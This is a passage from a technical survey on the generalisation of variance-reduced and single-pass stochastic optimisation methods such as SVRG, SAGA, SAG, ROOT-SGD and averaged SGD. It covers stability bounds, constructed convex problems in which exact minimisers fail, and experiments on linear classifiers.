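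They compared SVRG, SAGA and SGD on MNIST over eight passes, with step sizes of 0.01, 0.05, 0.25 and 1. For SVRG and SAGA, the distance grew with the number of passes and with the step size, as the theorems predict, and both methods behaved much like SGD. All feature vectors had length 1, so L was at most 1/4 and even the largest step size was within the theorems' limit of 1/(2L).

Lei and colleagues varied the loop length of SVRG from 0.01n to 10n on the a9a and w6a datasets, with a step size of 0.1. This had little effect on stability, which was only slightly worse for the longest loops. On the mushrooms dataset, they ran SVRG and SAGA for 100 passes and compared the measured distance with the theoretical bound. The bound was always larger, but it became tighter as training went on.

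These experiments support the claim that variance reduction does not make SGD noticeably less stable. They are weaker evidence about excess risk, because they measure distances between parameters rather than losses on new data. They also do not test the theorems for strongly convex losses, because they use no regulariser.

### SAG, SDCA and high-probability bounds

The proof does not carry over directly to SAG. SAG's direction is biased, so its correction to the SGD step does not have mean zero, and a proof would have to bound separately the product that vanishes for SVRG and SAGA. SDCA's steps on the dual problem do not have the required form either. Lei and colleagues leave other variance-reduced methods and non-convex losses for future work.

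For regularised problems with smooth losses, the endpoint bounds still apply to both methods, because their distance from w_ERM becomes negligible after enough passes. A step-by-step analysis would help most when a run stops early, since the endpoint bounds are least useful there.

The guarantees for SVRG and SAGA hold only on average over training sets and random draws. Markov's inequality gives only weak high-probability versions of them. Feldman and Vondrák's sharper inequalities do not apply directly because they require uniform stability, and Delta is an average over data sets.

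## Constructed problems in which minimising the training loss fails

The stability bounds for convex losses get worse as training continues, and the bound for w_ERM becomes useless when mu is very small. Weak proofs may not be the only reason, because researchers have constructed convex problems in which an almost perfect fit to the training data leads to high population risk. Most of these problems belong to stochastic convex optimisation, so one pass of SGD still learns them well. Unless stated otherwise, the parameters below lie in a ball of radius 1 and the slope G is a constant.

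### Coordinates that no example tests

The earliest problem of this kind comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, in *Stochastic Convex Optimization*. In a slightly simplified version, each example is a string of d random bits z_1, …, z_d, and the loss is

f(w; z) = Σ z_j w_j².

The task amounts to finding the centre of a distribution, here the origin, when each measurement is missing with probability one half. The population risk is R(w) = ½‖w‖², so the best parameters are w* = 0.

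With n = 10 and d = 10,240, any given coordinate has a bit of zero in all ten examples with probability 1/1,024, so there are about ten such unseen coordinates. A unit vector along one of them has a training risk R_n of 0, the lowest possible value, but a population risk R of 1/2. R has curvature 1 in every direction, but R_n is flat along the unseen coordinates. The same argument works for larger n if d grows like 2^n.

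The loss is smooth, with L = 2, whereas the original version takes the square root of the sum and so has a kink at the origin. The usual algorithms would not find the bad minimisers. Gradient descent, SGD, SAG and SVRG never change an unseen coordinate, because every training gradient is zero along it. They stay at the origin if they start there. If they start at a random point of length 1, the unseen coordinates make up only about a thousandth of its squared length, and the final population risk is about 0.0005.

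To rule out the good minimisers, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to every loss:

0.01 Σ 2^(−j) (w_j − 1)².

This term curves upwards in every direction, so R_n has a single minimiser. No other part of R_n depends on an unseen coordinate w_j, so without the constraint the minimiser would have w_j = 1 and therefore length at least 1. By convexity, the constrained minimiser lies on the surface of the ball, where the population risk is at least 1/2, compared with less than 0.01 at the origin.

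Every exact minimiser now fails, but this would affect only an extremely accurate algorithm. If the first unseen coordinate is number 1,000, the curvature along it is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰³, and gradient descent would need about 10³⁰³ steps to move far in that direction. Leaving all the unseen coordinates at zero raises the training risk by only about 10⁻³⁰³.

### The same failure with 6n parameters

A problem with 2^n parameters is unrealistic. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced the number to 6n by replacing the coordinate directions with unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most 1/2. A set of at least 2^(d/6) such vectors exists in d dimensions, so for n = 10, 60 parameters are enough for 1,024 vectors.

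Each example in Feldman's problem is a random subset V of these vectors, which includes each one with probability one half. The loss is

f(w; V) = max{1/2, max over v in V of vᵀw}.

With probability above one half, some vector v is in none of the n subsets. At w = v, the training risk is 1/2, the lowest possible value, but the population risk is 3/4, because half of all new examples contain v.

This loss has kinks, but Feldman also gives a smooth version, the sum over V of (max{0, vᵀw − 7/8})². The vectors are far enough apart that at most one term is non-zero at any w, which keeps the smoothness constant L at 2. The bad minimiser then has excess risk 1/128. In a third version, based on error-correcting codes, computing the loss takes only order d operations. So neither smoothness nor ease of computation rules out bad minimisers. But in each of these problems, w = 0 also minimises the training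 loss and has no excess risk.

### Gradient descent and repeated passes of SGD

Gradient descent can nevertheless be as bad as the worst minimiser. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proves that with eta = 1/√T and up to order n^1.5 steps, its excess risk can be of order

d/n + 1/√n.

Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff had shown that no ERM does worse than this, up to logarithmic factors. Once d is of order n, the bound is a constant. An earlier construction, in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024), needed on the order of n² parameters.

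Livni adds a second function to a loss of Feldman's type to steer gradient descent. The first step uses all n examples, so the resulting parameters can encode the whole training set. Kinks in the second function then make the later steps raise selected coordinates until w points towards a vector that none of the training examples contain.

Tiny steps avoid the problem. An upper bound by Bassily and co-authors, which Livni cites, limits the excess risk of gradient descent to order

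1/(eta T) + eta T/n + eta√T.

With T = n² steps and eta = 1/n^1.5, all three terms equal 1/√n. But each step of gradient descent is a full pass over the data, so with n = 100,000 it would need ten billion passes to get a guarantee that SGD has after one pass.

SGD loses this advantage once it repeats examples. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* shows that with step size eta = 1/√n, its excess risk after two passes can be a constant that does not shrink as n grows. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk after T steps is exactly of order 1/(eta T) + eta√T. The best step size, about T^(−3/4), gives an excess risk of order T^(−1/4). For n = 100,000 and ignoring constants, that is 0.05 after two passes, compared with 0.003 after one. Getting back to 0.003 takes n² steps, or 100,000 passes.

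During its first pass, SGD cannot move towards a solution tailored to the full training set, because it has not yet seen the remaining examples. The same paper shows that after one pass with step size eta = 1/√n, the training risk can still exceed its minimum by a constant, even though the excess risk on new data is of order 1/√n. SGD can therefore perform well on new data without reaching a low training risk.

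### A problem in which every accurate solution fails

In Feldman's problem, the outcome depends on which minimiser the algorithm finds. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) constructs a problem with 6n parameters and a unique exact minimiser. With probability at least one half over the training set, every w_out with an optimisation error below a constant times n^(−3/2) has an excess risk above some constant. This result settles a question that Feldman had left open.

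There are 2n possible examples, all equally likely, so a training set of n leaves at least half of them unseen. Burla and Livni split the parameters into a message part of length 2n and a code part of length 4n. The loss has three main components.

- **A linear term for each example.** Its slope identifies the example, so at the minimum of R_n the message part records which examples are in the training set.
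- **A link between the two parts.** This convex function is the same for all examples. It pulls the code part towards a codeword that corresponds to the recorded training set.
- **A loss of Feldman's type on the code part.** Moving towards that codeword costs nothing on the training examples but raises the loss on all the unseen ones.

The pull on the code part has strength of order n^(−3/2), and a weak regulariser of strength mu pulls it back towards zero. The two balance at a distance of order 1/(mu n^1.5) from zero. With mu = n^(−3/2), both this distance and the excess risk are constant.

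The constants in the proof are small. For losses with slope up to 7, the lower bound on excess risk is less than 0.05, and for n = 100,000 the proof applies only to optimisation errors below about 10⁻¹³. At an optimisation error of order 1/√n, some solution always performs well, such as a suitably regularised minimiser. Burla and Livni leave open whether all solutions can fail at accuracies between 1/√n and n^(−3/2).

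They also prove that gradient descent can have high excess risk well before it reaches such accuracy. For eta T above √n, this risk can be √(eta T/n^1.5), up to a constant factor. At eta T = n, that is n^(−1/4), or about 0.06 for n = 100,000.

### What this means for linearly convergent methods

SAG and its relatives can easily reach these accuracies on a well-conditioned problem. In the running example, reducing the error from 1 to n^(−3/2) takes 138 passes at SAG's proved rate and 38 at SAGA's. Reducing it to 10⁻¹³ takes 239 passes for SAG and 66 for SAGA. If Burla and Livni's problem were equally well conditioned, these methods would soon reach a solution that does badly on unseen data.

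But their losses have kinks, so the convergence theorems for SAG, SAGA and SVRG do not apply, and Burla and Livni say that their lower bounds do not cover smooth losses. A standard smoothing argument gives a partial answer, although they do not make it themselves. Replace each f_i(w) with the minimum over u of

f_i(u) + (L/2)‖u − w‖².

The new loss is L-smooth and at most G²/(2L) lower than the old one. If L is a large enough multiple of n^1.5, an accurate minimiser of the new training risk also minimises the old one accurately enough for the original theorem to apply, so this minimiser fails too. The new problem is smooth and strongly convex, so methods such as SVRG converge linearly to its bad solution.

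However, convergence is very slow, because L is of order n^1.5 and mu is of order n^(−1.5), which makes kappa of order n³. The guarantee is of order n² log n passes for SVRG and n log n for accelerated methods. For n = 100,000, even the accelerated methods would need more than a million passes, ignoring constants. A better construction might work with a smaller L, so this calculation does not rule out failure after fewer passes.

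For SGD and gradient descent, the stability bounds of Hardt and colleagues rule out some failures on smooth losses. With eta = 1/√n and a smoothness constant L of at most 2√n, the bounds limit the expected generalisation gap after two passes of SGD to 4G²/√n, so the collapse after the second pass cannot happen. The losses in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* are differentiable, but gradient descent fails on them after n steps with eta = 1/√n, so by the same argument their L must grow with n.

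### Lower bounds for smooth losses

Smooth losses allow overfitting too, but more slowly. Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove that the excess risk of both gradient descent and SGD can be of order

1/(eta T) + eta T/n.

This matches the known upper bound, and it can happen with only one parameter if w can take any real value. Let f(w; z) = zw + |w|/√n, with the kink at zero rounded off, where z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The population risk is |w|/√n, which is lowest at w = 0. But in about 5 per cent of training sets, the average of z is at least 2/√n away from zero. The training risk then falls as w moves away from zero in one direction, and gradient descent moves at least eta/√n that way in each step. After T steps, |w| is about eta T/√n and the excess risk is about eta T/n.

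The best choice of eta T is √n, which gives an excess risk of order 1/√n. Burla and Livni object that the excess risk in such examples reaches a constant only when |w| is of order √n. They see this as a defect of the unconstrained problem, not of the algorithm, because the losses can be arbitrarily large when w has no limit.

The bounds are better when one w minimises the loss on every example. For eta T up to order n, the worst-case excess risk is then of order 1/(eta T) + 1/n + eta T/n². For longer training, the known upper bounds rise, but the lower bound of Zhang, Teng and Zhang does not. They conjecture that longer training does no harm in this case, and support this with analyses of one-parameter problems and linear regression.

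Some researchers think that flat minima, around which the training risk changes little, generalise better than sharp ones. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs smooth, non-negative convex losses for which flat minima have a population risk that stays constant as the training set grows, and sharp ones generalise optimally. A gradient method designed to find flat minima finds one quickly, but its solution's population risk can still stay constant.

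| Problem | Parameters | What can fail | Smooth losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits | order 2^n | some exact minimisers | yes |
| Random bits with the extra term | order 2^n | the only exact minimiser | yes, but mu is exponentially small |
| Feldman | 6n | some exact minimisers | yes, in one version |
| Livni | order n | gradient descent with eta = 1/√T | no |
| *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* | about 512n | SGD after two passes with eta = 1/√n | no |
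| Burla and Livni | 6n | every solution with error of order n^(−3/2) | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | gradient descent and SGD when eta T is of order n | yes, but w is unbounded |

None of the problems in the table has all three of a fixed L, bounded parameters and a mu large enough for SAG or SVRG to reach a bad solution in a few hundred passes.

### Why strong convexity does not contradict these results

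Burla and Livni's training problem is strongly convex, so its ERM has an expected excess risk of at most 2G²/(mu n). But mu is only n^(−3/2), which makes the bound 2G²√n. This grows with n and is too loose to rule out the ERM's failure.

For larger mu, up to 1/√n, an adjusted construction gives a problem where the excess risk of the ERM can provably be of order 1/(mu n^1.5). The table compares this with the upper bound for n = 100,000, ignoring constants.

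| mu | Lower bound, 1/(mu n^1.5) | Upper bound, 1/(mu n) |
|---|---|---|
| n^(−3/2) = 0.00000003 | 1 | 316 |
| 1/n = 0.00001 | 0.003 | 1 |
| 1/√n = 0.003 | 0.00001 | 0.003 |

In general, no method can guarantee an excess risk below order 1/√n, or 0.003, on convex problems, so the lower bound for the ERM is worse than what other methods achieve only when mu is below 1/n. Nobody knows where the true worst case lies between the two bounds, but Burla and Livni state that the upper bound has the right order when mu is above 1/√n, as in the running example.

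If L is of order one and mu is below 1/n, then kappa is larger than n. The proved failures of the ERM therefore occur where SAG and SVRG lose their fast rates.

### Regularisation as a remedy

Minimising the training loss works in all the bounded problems if (lambda/2)‖w‖² is added to the loss, with lambda of order 1/√n. The bound for regularised ERMs then gives an excess risk of order GB/√n for any number of parameters.

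Without regularisation, the ERM in the random-bits problem with the extra term had length 1. With n = 10 and lambda = 1/√10, its length is below 0.04, because the regulariser easily outweighs the small pull along the unseen coordinates. In Burla and Livni's problem, with lambda = 1/√n, the code part moves a distance of order 1/n instead of a constant distance.

The regularised solution no longer accurately minimises the original training risk. Its error there can be of order 1/√n, far above the n^(−3/2) at which every solution fails in Burla and Livni's original problem. But an algorithm can safely minimise the regularised training risk to any accuracy. With lambda = 1/√n, an error of n^(−3/2) in that objective adds at most G√(2/n) to the population risk, so good performance on unseen data is still guaranteed. If L is of order one, kappa is only about √n, and SAG reaches this accuracy in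 138 passes for n = 100,000.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that such high accuracy is sometimes necessary. When the regulariser is added to their original random-bits loss (the version with the square root), moving a distance t along an unseen coordinate raises the training risk by only λt²/2 but the population risk by at least t/2. An optimisation error of e can therefore lead to an excess risk of order √(e/λ).

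Other restrictions on the weights also fail. In the more general version of the random-bits problem, the centre can be anywhere in the ball. If it is at the origin, an ERM restricted to weights of length at most r can still have a population risk of r/2, so r has to shrink towards zero. If the centre is at distance 1, r has to be close to 1. No r fixed in advance works for both cases. Feldman shows that an l1 penalty can fail too. He moves the construction to a region where all the weights are positive, which makes the penalty linear, and cancels it with a linear term in each loss.

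Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, prove more generally that if any method can learn a problem with bounded losses, then so can some stable method whose optimisation error on the training loss tends to zero as n grows. Exact minimisation may still fail on such a problem.

Stopping early is another remedy. For smooth losses, the step size times the number of steps, eta T, matters rather than the number of passes. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* shows that SGD with momentum can make arbitrarily many passes and keep an excess risk of order √(R(w*)/n) if the step size is inversely proportional to the number of steps.

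### How much worst cases say about real data

Each lower bound shows that a bad problem exists, but not that such problems are common. Burla and Livni acknowledge this objection to their work, which considers typical minimisers but not typical problems. They reply that one-pass SGD and regularised ERMs succeed on every problem in stochastic convex optimisation, so the success of these methods cannot depend on a general property of accurate minimisers.

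These problems differ from real ones mainly in the form of the loss, not in the number of parameters. Real problems can also have many parameters, and the version of RCV1 with 20,242 stories has more than twice as many features as stories. Linear predictors with bounded weights and features have uniform convergence for any d, so every accurate minimiser performs well if n is large enough. Therefore, none of the constructions with bounded parameters can take this form.

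Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this covers most convex prediction problems. A typical loss falls with the model's score when the label is positive and rises with it when the label is negative. For the loss to be convex in w in both cases, the score generally has to be both convex and concave in w, and therefore linear. SDCA applies only to regularised linear predictors, so the constructions for general convex losses have little relevance to it.

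Linear predictors can still overfit if their weights grow without limit. When a linear classifier can get every training label right, gradient descent on the unregularised logistic loss keeps increasing the weights. *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2023) shows that the logistic loss on new data can eventually become as large as a constant, while the proportion of mistakes does not worsen in the same way. Scaling up the weights does not change any predictions, but it makes the classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes, which increases the loss.

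In other problems, repeated passes help. For linear regression where the population risk is strongly convex, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds that multi-pass SGD with a suitable step size has an excess risk of about sigma²d/(2n), where sigma² is the noise variance, d is the dimension and n is the number of training examples. This is the best possible rate, and one pass of plain SGD can be worse by a factor that grows with the condition number, whatever the step sizes.

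## Variance reduction in a single pass over fresh data

Plain SGD has a guarantee on new data after one pass, but can be less accurate than the ERM by a factor that grows with the condition number. Frostig and colleagues remove this factor by adding variance reduction to the single pass. Their algorithm, streaming SVRG, uses each example once and never minimises the training loss, yet for very large n its excess risk is almost equal to the ERM's.

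### The accuracy of the ERM

Convergence rates that ignore constant factors are too coarse for this comparison. *Enhancing Stochastic Optimization for Statistical Efficiency Using ROOT-SGD with Diminishing Stepsize* (Zhang and Li, 2024) points out that such rates do not distinguish an algorithm that throws away half of its training data from one that uses all of it.

A short calculation gives the constant. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of R at w*. The gradient of R_n is zero at w_ERM, so for large n a linear approximation around w* gives

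w_ERM ≈ w* − H⁻¹∇R_n(w*).

Near w*, the excess risk of w is about ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*). For the ERM, this equals ½∇R_n(w*)ᵀH⁻¹∇R_n(w*). Since ∇R_n(w*) is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, the expected value is sigma²/n, where

sigma² = ½ E[∇f(w*)ᵀH⁻¹∇f(w*)]

and f is the loss on a random example. From here on, sigma² has this meaning. Frostig and colleagues take sigma²/n as their benchmark. They prove that the expected excess risk of the ERM differs from it by a relative error of order √(log(dn)/n), apart from a small term for rare failures.

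For least squares with the loss ½(xᵀw − y)², suppose that y is xᵀw* plus independent noise with mean zero and variance v. The gradient at w* is then minus the noise times x, and H is Sigma. Because xᵀSigma⁻¹x has mean d,

sigma² = ½ v E[xᵀSigma⁻¹x] = vd/2.

The benchmark is vd/(2n), which does not depend on the condition number. It equals 0.005 for d = 100 features, n = 10,000 examples and v = 1. If the true relationship is not linear, the prediction error of w* replaces the noise, and errors on unusual feature vectors count more. For a correct logistic model, the benchmark is d/(2n), a classical result that Ostrovskii and Bach (2018) review in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*.

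### Streaming SVRG

The algorithm starts from some snapshot s and works in stages.

1. Draw k new examples and average their gradients at s. Call the average g.
2. Starting from s, take a random number of steps between 1 and m. Each step draws one new example, with loss f, and moves from w to w − eta(∇f(w) − ∇f(s) + g).
3. Use the final parameters as the next snapshot, and multiply k by a fixed factor b.

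Ordinary SVRG computes the full gradient ∇R_n(s) instead of g and draws its examples from the training set. Streaming SVRG stores only a few vectors of length d. Since k grows and m does not, the later stages consist mostly of averaging gradients at a single point, which many machines can do in parallel.

*Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) notes that one pass over a stored data set works as well as a data stream if the order does not depend on the data.

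### Why the proof does not need the training risk

The convergence proof for SVRG would apply directly to R if g were equal to ∇R(s). Let xi = g − ∇R(s) be the error. Because g averages the gradients at s over k new examples, xi has mean zero given s, and its expected squared length is 1/k times that for a single example. The proof requires no bound on a generalisation gap and no argument that R_n is close to R or has similar curvature.

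During the inner loop xi stays fixed, so the steps follow, on average, the gradient of R(w) + xiᵀw. If R is quadratic, the minimiser of this function is w* − H⁻¹xi, and its excess risk is ½xiᵀH⁻¹xi. Once s is close to w*, xi is nearly an average of k gradients at w*, so the expected excess risk is about sigma²/k, the same as for an ERM trained on k examples. If the last batch contains nearly all the data, k is almost n.

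Let h(w) now be the excess risk R(w) − R(w*), and let mu be the strong convexity constant of R. Frostig and colleagues prove that one stage gives

E[h(s_new)] ≤ rho h(s) + [(alpha + 2L eta)/((1 − 4L eta)k)] (√(kappa h(s)) + sigma)²,

where rho = (1/(mu eta m) + 4L eta)/(1 − 4L eta). The factor rho is almost the same as in ordinary SVRG. The term √(kappa h(s)) reflects the additional gradient noise at a snapshot far from w*. The constant alpha limits how much flatter R can be elsewhere than at w*: it is the smallest number for which the curvature at w* is at most alpha times the curvature at any other point, in every direction. It is 1 for least squares and never more than kappa.

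Comparing streaming SVRG with the ERM requires a concentration argument to show that the ERM cannot do much better than sigma²/n. Frostig and colleagues prove this separately, and the guarantee for streaming SVRG does not depend on it.

### The guarantee and its price

The main theorem requires R to be strongly convex and twice differentiable, and the loss on every example to be L-smooth. The user chooses b ≥ 3 and a power p ≥ 2, which determine the step size, loop length and batch sizes. If w_0 is the starting point and n is at least b^(p² + 6p) kappa, the expected excess risk is at most

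((1 + 4/b) √alpha sigma/√n + √(h(w_0) (alpha kappa/n)^p))².

For least squares, a large b brings the leading term close to sigma²/n, and a large p makes the effect of the starting point fall as a high power of kappa/n. If the batches grow slightly faster than geometrically and the steps shrink from stage to stage, the ratio of the method's risk to the ERM's tends to 1, and the effect of the starting point falls faster than any power of 1/n.

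For other losses, the factor alpha remains unless R is also self-concordant, which limits how quickly its curvature can change, and the gradients at w* are not too heavy-tailed. The first batch must then be of order kappa², which is 100 million examples for kappa = 10,000, ignoring constants. Frostig and colleagues adapt this result to regularised logistic regression.

The theorem's constants were not optimised and are enormous. With b = 3 and p = 2, it requires 43 million times kappa examples, and its leading term is still 5.4 times the benchmark. The one-stage bound allows better settings. For least squares with eta = 1/(50L), m = 500 kappa and batches that double, the bound settles at about 3.7 times sigma²/n once the batches are much larger than m. For kappa = 10,000, this takes at least tens of millions of examples. Getting within 10 per cent of the benchmark takes far longer loops,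 of about six million times kappa steps, with eta = 1/(5,000L) and b = 25.

With n = 100,000 and kappa = 10,000, as in the running example, neither calculation gives a useful guarantee. More computation cannot make up for the shortage of examples, because the proof allows each example to be used only once.

### Averaged SGD

A much simpler single-pass method also matches the ERM in the limit. Polyak and Juditsky showed in 1992 that it is enough to run SGD and return the average of its iterates. The reason is easiest to see for a quadratic R and a fixed step size. Let zeta_k be the gradient noise at step k. Adding up all n steps and rearranging gives

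average of (w_k − w*) = H⁻¹[(w_0 − w_n)/(eta n) − average of zeta_k].

The noise term has the same form as the error of the ERM. In mean estimation with eta = 0.1 and data of variance v, the last SGD iterate's mean squared distance from the true mean stays at a noise floor of about 0.053v. For the average of 100,000 iterates it is about 0.00001v, the same as for the sample mean, which is the ERM here.

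The starting point contributes (w_0 − w_n)/(eta n), so its effect on the excess risk falls only as 1/n². Dieuleveut and Bach proved a finite-sample guarantee of this kind for linear regression around the time Frostig and colleagues published theirs. Averaging only the later iterates makes the starting point's effect fall exponentially. Chen, Ding and Fang (2026), in *Accelerating Single-Pass SGD for Generalized Linear Prediction*, state that this variant needs on the order of kappa log(1/eps) + sigma²/eps examples to reach excess risk eps when the linear model is correct.

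When R is not quadratic, the average of the gradients differs from the gradient at the average, so with a fixed step size the averaged iterate usually settles slightly away from w*. Polyak and Juditsky therefore shrink the steps in proportion to 1/k^c, with c between ½ and 1. Their result is asymptotic, so it does not show how soon the method matches the ERM. One can instead keep the step size fixed and combine the averages from runs with different step sizes so that most of the bias cancels. *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with the Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* proves that the error of this method has the optimal leading term.

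### ROOT-SGD

Streaming SVRG discards its gradient estimate at the end of every stage. Li, Mou and colleagues (2022), in *ROOT-SGD*, keep a single estimate v_t and update it with every new example. If f_t is the loss on example t, the algorithm computes

v_t = ∇f_t(w_{t−1}) + ((t − 1)/t)(v_{t−1} − ∇f_t(w_{t−2})),

w_t = w_{t−1} − eta v_t.

For mean estimation, where f_t(w) = ½‖w − z_t‖², the update gives v_t = w_{t−1} − (z_1 + … + z_t)/t. This is exactly the full gradient over all the examples so far, at the current parameters, although the algorithm has stored none of them. For other losses, v_t only approximates the full gradient, because each gradient difference comes from a single example.

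The algorithm first averages gradients at the starting point without moving. It then makes several short runs, each restarting the estimate, and one long run. If the curvature of R changes smoothly near w*, the expected excess risk is sigma²/n plus a remainder of order n^(−3/2), up to logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues show that a remainder of this order is unavoidable in a natural setting.

They compare this with earlier guarantees. The table's last two columns show the remainder as a fraction of the leading term, ignoring constants and logarithms. The results for averaged SGD concern the squared distance to w*, and the streaming SVRG row shows the best case of its bound.

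| Method | Remainder | n = 100,000 | n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming SVRG | at least n^(−8/7) | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Averaged SGD, 2011 analysis | n^(−7/6) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Averaged SGD, later analyses | n^(−5/4) | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| ROOT-SGD | n^(−3/2) | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

The constants again matter more than the table suggests. In the theorem, each short run of ROOT-SGD takes 7,340/(eta mu) examples, and eta is at most 1/56 divided by the smoothness constant of R. The number of examples in a short run is therefore at least 411,000 times the condition number of R.

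The best step size also depends on n, which is a problem when the user does not know how much data will arrive. Zhang and Li replace it with a shrinking step size that does not depend on n, and keep the n^(−3/2) remainder. They also construct a problem where a standard version of averaged SGD fails to reach the optimal rate but ROOT-SGD succeeds. In this problem, the curvature of R is continuous at w* but can change abruptly nearby.

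### Momentum in a single pass

Variance reduction improves the statistical term in these bounds, but the number of examples needed to remove the effect of the starting point still grows in proportion to kappa. Chen and colleagues use momentum to reduce this number for losses that depend on w only through the score xᵀw. Their algorithm solves a sequence of regularised problems that resemble linear regression, with momentum both within and between them.

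The improvement depends on the features. Consider least squares with 100 independent Gaussian features, 99 with variance 1 and one with variance 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for streaming SVRG requires about 30,000 examples before the excess risk starts to become small, and the new bound requires about 3,300. If all the variances were equal, there would be no improvement.

For other losses, let a be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss as a function of the score. In logistic regression with scores between −5 and 5, a is about 38. The statistical term is proportional to a in the new bound, but in the bound for streaming SVRG it is proportional to a² in the worst case when R is not assumed to be self-concordant. Chen and colleagues conclude that momentum helps more than variance reduction in this setting, and their proof does not use variance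 reduction.

### The conjecture about the ERM

If Frostig and colleagues are right that a tight analysis of the training risk is attainable, such an analysis would show that a method such as SAG or SVRG, run on the training set, also reaches the benchmark.

Such a proof needs a sharp bound for the exact ERM and an argument that extends it to approximate minimisers. Ostrovskii and Bach supply a bound for the exact ERM, using self-concordance to find how many examples it needs to reach the asymptotically optimal rate. For logistic regression with a correct model, a sufficient number is of order d² times a factor that depends on the curvature at w*. Under stronger assumptions on the features, the dependence on d is nearly linear. *Beyond Least-Squares* (2019) uses the same property to bound the excess risk of regularised ERMs with high probability.

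For least squares, the extension to approximate minimisers is short. Suppose n is large enough for the training curvature to be at least half the true curvature in every direction. If w_out has optimisation error e, the triangle inequality gives

√h(w_out) ≤ √h(w_ERM) + √(2e).

An optimisation error of one thousandth of the ERM's excess risk therefore raises the excess risk by at most 9 per cent. With 100 Gaussian features, 10,000 examples and noise variance 1, that error is about 0.000005. SAG is guaranteed to reach it after about 98 passes, starting from an optimisation error of one. The single-pass theorems give no useful guarantee at this sample size.

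For logistic regression, the same argument gives a bound of the right order near w*, where the training curvature is within a constant factor of the true curvature. Bringing the constant close to 1 also requires bounding how far R departs from a quadratic between w* and w_out.

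## Experiments on convex problems

The bounds on population risk are usually too loose to predict how SAG, SVRG or SDCA will perform on a particular problem, so measurements are also needed. The main papers on these methods include experiments with linear classifiers on training and held-out data. *Stop Wasting My Gradients* (Babanezhad, Ahmed et al., 2015) reports similar experiments on modified versions of SVRG.

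| Study | Examples per data set | lambda | Held-out measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Roux and colleagues | 6,339 to 290,506 for training | 1/n | loss and error rate |
| Johnson and Zhang | 20,242 to 290,506 for training | 0.00001 or 0.001 | error rate |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Zhang | 29,882 to 781,265 for training | several values | error rate |
| Babanezhad and colleagues | 12,678 to 697,641 in total | 1/n | error rate |

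The SDCA experiments used the hinge loss and a smoothed version of it. The other experiments used logistic regression, and Babanezhad and colleagues also tried a smoothed hinge loss.

### Reaching the best test performance sooner

Le Roux and colleagues compared SAG with three full-gradient methods and four versions of SGD over 30 passes, training on half of each data set and testing on the other half. SAG often reached the lowest test loss in fewer passes than the other methods. They plot these results but do not list the number of passes.

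The comparison put SGD at a disadvantage because its step sizes were not tuned to the data. One version, Pegasos, uses the step size 1/(lambda k) at step k, which is n/k when lambda is 1/n. On the quantum data set, this step size is still 1 after a full pass, more than 2,000 times the 1/L that Schmidt and colleagues give for these data. In a second experiment, Le Roux and colleagues gave every basic method its best step size among powers of ten. SGD then beat the full-gradient methods in the first few passes, but this experiment has no test results because it used all the data for training.

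Johnson and Zhang tuned SGD more thoroughly, trying many settings of two schedules for shrinking the step size. Their SVRG runs began with one pass of SGD and then used inner loops of 2n steps. They ran three data sets for 30 passes and CIFAR-10, which contains small images in ten classes, for 100. SVRG performed about as well as SDCA overall and clearly better than the tuned SGD. But they chose the SGD schedule by its training loss, and a schedule chosen on held-out data might have done better on the test set.

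Shalev-Shwartz and Zhang found that SDCA reached the lowest test error faster than SGD on physics abstracts, news stories and forest data. But they ran SDCA with the smoothed hinge loss and SGD with the plain one. In a separate comparison, they ran SDCA with both losses, and the test error fell faster with the smoothed one. Part of SDCA's advantage over SGD may therefore come from the loss rather than the algorithm.

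Babanezhad and colleagues focused on the early passes, when the test error typically falls most. Ordinary SVRG starts slowly because it computes a full gradient, which takes one pass over the data, before its first step. Their version estimates the snapshot gradient from a random batch of training examples, doubles the batch every round, and takes one inner step per example in the batch. With n = 100,000 and two gradients per inner step, it completes 15 rounds and 32,767 steps in less than one pass. They prove that convergence remains linear if the error in the snapshot gradient shrinks geometrically.

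According to the main text, the growing batch always gave a better test error than the full gradient. The appendix, which covers ten runs per data set, shows a clear advantage on the largest problems but little or none on the smaller ones. The appendix is the better guide, since the plots in the main text show a single run on one data set. Another version, which takes plain SGD steps on examples outside the current batch, sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

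### Lower training loss with little change on test data

Once the test error is near its lowest value, reducing the training loss much further usually has little effect on test error. Babanezhad and colleagues saw this when they sped up SVRG for the smoothed hinge loss. Examples that the classifier gets right by a wide margin have zero gradient under this loss, so the algorithm can skip those whose gradient has repeatedly been zero. Skipping them often improved the training loss substantially but had a smaller effect on test performance.

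Another experiment sampled examples in proportion to the length of their gradients at the snapshot. On the covertype forest data, the algorithm seemed to settle at a training loss above the minimum, yet its test error was close to the best, so an accurate solution was unnecessary here.

With a regulariser, the test loss must eventually level off as the optimisation error e shrinks, because it differs from the test loss of w_ERM by at most G√(2e/mu), the bound given earlier. For logistic loss with feature vectors of length at most 1, this difference is at most 0.045 when lambda = 0.001 and e = 10⁻⁶. For lambda = 0.00001, the same guarantee requires e = 10⁻⁸. The covertype result suggests that test performance can level off well before the bound guarantees it.

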